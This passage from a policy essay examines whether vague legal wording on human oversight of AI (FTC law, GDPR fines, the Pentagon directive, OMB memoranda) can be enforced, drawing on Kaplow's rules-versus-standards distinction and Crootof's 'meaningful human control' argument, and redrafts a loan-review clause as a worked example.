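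Companies' public statements fall under consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. If a lender advertises that "a trained officer reads every refused application", the FTC can ask for the records and check the claim against them. If the lender advertises "appropriate human oversight", the FTC has little to disprove. Exact promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

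The UN expert group's report, the OECD's principles and national strategies do not give anyone even this much power to enforce their wording. A court can convict a commander for deliberately attacking civilians, but not for failing to exercise "control and human judgment" as the UN report describes it.

### Few sanctions for poor oversight

Few known sanctions have been based on inadequate human oversight. None can yet be imposed for a breach of Article 14, because the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

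The clearest examples come from Italy, where the data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. The company had not properly secured its riders' right to have a person intervene in automated decisions, including decisions that could take work away from them. The fines also covered other breaches, so they don't show how much a company would be fined for inadequate oversight alone.

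Other cases that look similar were about whether the company had explained its automated decisions. A missing explanation is easier to prove than a careless review. The Uber drivers showed that the company's human reviews were only symbolic, but they won an explanation. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not adequately explained its automated refusals of credit card applications.

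In the United States, the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes close to enforcing a duty of human oversight. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and employees followed or confronted them. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or adequately trained the employees who acted on its alerts. It treated these failures as an unfair practice rather than a broken promise. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such technology for surveillance for five years.

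### The dispute over open wording

The short list of sanctions could mean the wording is too vague to enforce. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticise the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate" undefined. If the body bound by the duty also decides what is appropriate, it can declare whatever it already does sufficient.

Defenders of open wording reply that no single level of oversight would suit every case. Just Security lists factors that matter for a weapon, including its function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways it might fail. Civilian uses vary even more. Friedler and Selbst note that the budget office's memoranda have to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. Requiring 15 minutes of human review for every output would be absurd for the bullfrog software and perhaps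 too lax for the suicide-risk software.

They also argue that some systems must act too quickly for a person to approve the action first. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Exact rules may also soon be out of date. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technologies.

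*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, offers a way to sort out these arguments. It distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone acts. A judge or official settles the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because people must guess what a court will decide and the court must work it out each time. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that often recur in much the same form, and standards for rare or varied ones.

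By this reasoning, a hospital that sorts 600 cases every shift or a lender that refuses 2,000 applications a week needs a rule. The circumstances of an attack on a particular target in a particular town are less likely to recur, which supports leaving more to judgment.

Kaplow's account also shows that a standard depends on someone other than the duty-holder giving it content afterwards. The GDPR's word "solely" was vague too, but regulators and courts, in the SCHUFA and Uber cases among others, turned it into tests that a lender can fail. No court or outside regulator has interpreted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has been in the Pentagon's directive since 2012. So the critics are right about the directive, though the defenders are largely right about the GDPR.

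The arguments about speed and obsolescence are weaker than they look. Instead of demanding approval of each shot, a rule could require a weapon to disable itself after two hours or one strike, whichever comes first. That limit would work however fast the weapon acts. As for obsolescence, the White House has ordered the department to review the directive every year, so a badly chosen number need not last long.

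### Crootof's floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, observes that the phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because governments could understand it differently. One might require a person to approve each action, another might accept a veto, and a third might consider the original programming enough. Crootof sees advantages in keeping the phrase imprecise, since the technology changes quickly. But she argues that existing humanitarian law sets a minimum, so no government may interpret the phrase in a way that undermines the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

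This minimum standard rules out some interpretations even without an agreed definition. A government could not count a weapon as under meaningful control if its users could not tell whether it would distinguish soldiers from civilians. The standard also limits demands for more control, because requiring human approval would be hard to defend if it made attacks less accurate.

The strength of this minimum depends on the underlying law. In the example of the radar beside the school, Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Norway would probably conclude that someone must be able to recall the weapon where feasible. Israel could answer, as it argued in Geneva, that the commander's assessment before launch was enough. Governments there could not even agree that the listed safeguards were mandatory. Crootof's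 argument offers a way to interpret the phrase, but a court would still be needed to apply it.

### One clause in front of an inspector

Both sides can be tested against a clause in the 2025 memorandum: "Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." Suppose software at a federal agency recommends which loan applications to refuse. An inspector finds that one official confirmed 140 refusals in a seven-hour day, spending three minutes on each. The agency replies that the software is accurate and that applicants can appeal.

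To find a breach, the inspector would have to establish what "suitable" oversight of loans involves. That might take expert evidence, a comparison with similar agencies and a sample of wrong refusals that a longer review would have caught, all of which the agency could dispute.

The inspector does have one better source, the impact assessment. The memorandum requires it to include an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepted the risk. If the agency assumed 15 minutes for each refusal in its assessment, it has failed by its own measure. This supports the defenders of standards, because the agency's own records can help define "suitable", although a cautious agency would leave the number out of its next assessment.

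The clause could instead read:

> Where AI is a principal basis for refusing a federal loan, the agency must name the officials who review refusals and authorise them in writing to reverse a refusal without a supervisor's consent. One of these officials must read the full application and record reasons before the refusal goes out, and the agency must give no official more than 25 refusals to review in a day. Each quarter, the agency must have someone outside the loan office add 50 old applications with known errors to the officials' queue, and must publish how many the officials correct. If they correct fewer than 40, the agency must stop issuing these refusals within one working day, until the officials pass a new test. The agency must keep a log of each review for three years.

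At 15 minutes each, 25 refusals take six and a quarter hours, which fits into a working day. The inspector now needs the letter of authority, the log and the test results.

| What the inspector finds | Under "suitable" | Under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the refusals | Breach on almost any reading | Breach |
| One official confirmed 140 in a day | Open to argument | Breach |
| Officials corrected 20 of 50 planted errors, and the agency carried on | Strong evidence, but no threshold | Breach |
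| An official took 15 minutes but copied the software's reasons | Open to argument | Still open to argument |

The first row shows that even the vague clause sets a minimum requirement, much as Crootof argues about weapons. The last row shows that exact wording can't force anyone to think, although the planted errors should eventually expose a reviewer who doesn't.

The numbers also create problems. Officials who catch 80% of such errors on average would still fail a 50-case test about four times in ten by chance, so the agency would need reviewers who do better than the threshold. Officials who catch 90% would fail about once in a hundred. A limit of 25 is also too high for complicated farm loans and too low for simple ones.

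The new wording also covers only loans, and OMB could not write a separate version for every use of AI in government. OMB could keep "suitable" as the general duty and require each agency to publish its own limits and testing thresholds before using a high-impact system. Each agency would then do the laborious part of rule-making for the decisions it knows best. OMB would need to reject thresholds that were too easy to meet, because otherwise agencies would be using numbers to define their own duties.

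None of this would let a refused applicant sue for a breach of the memorandum, because only Congress could create that right. But the applicant could use the log and the published test results to challenge the refusal by other means.
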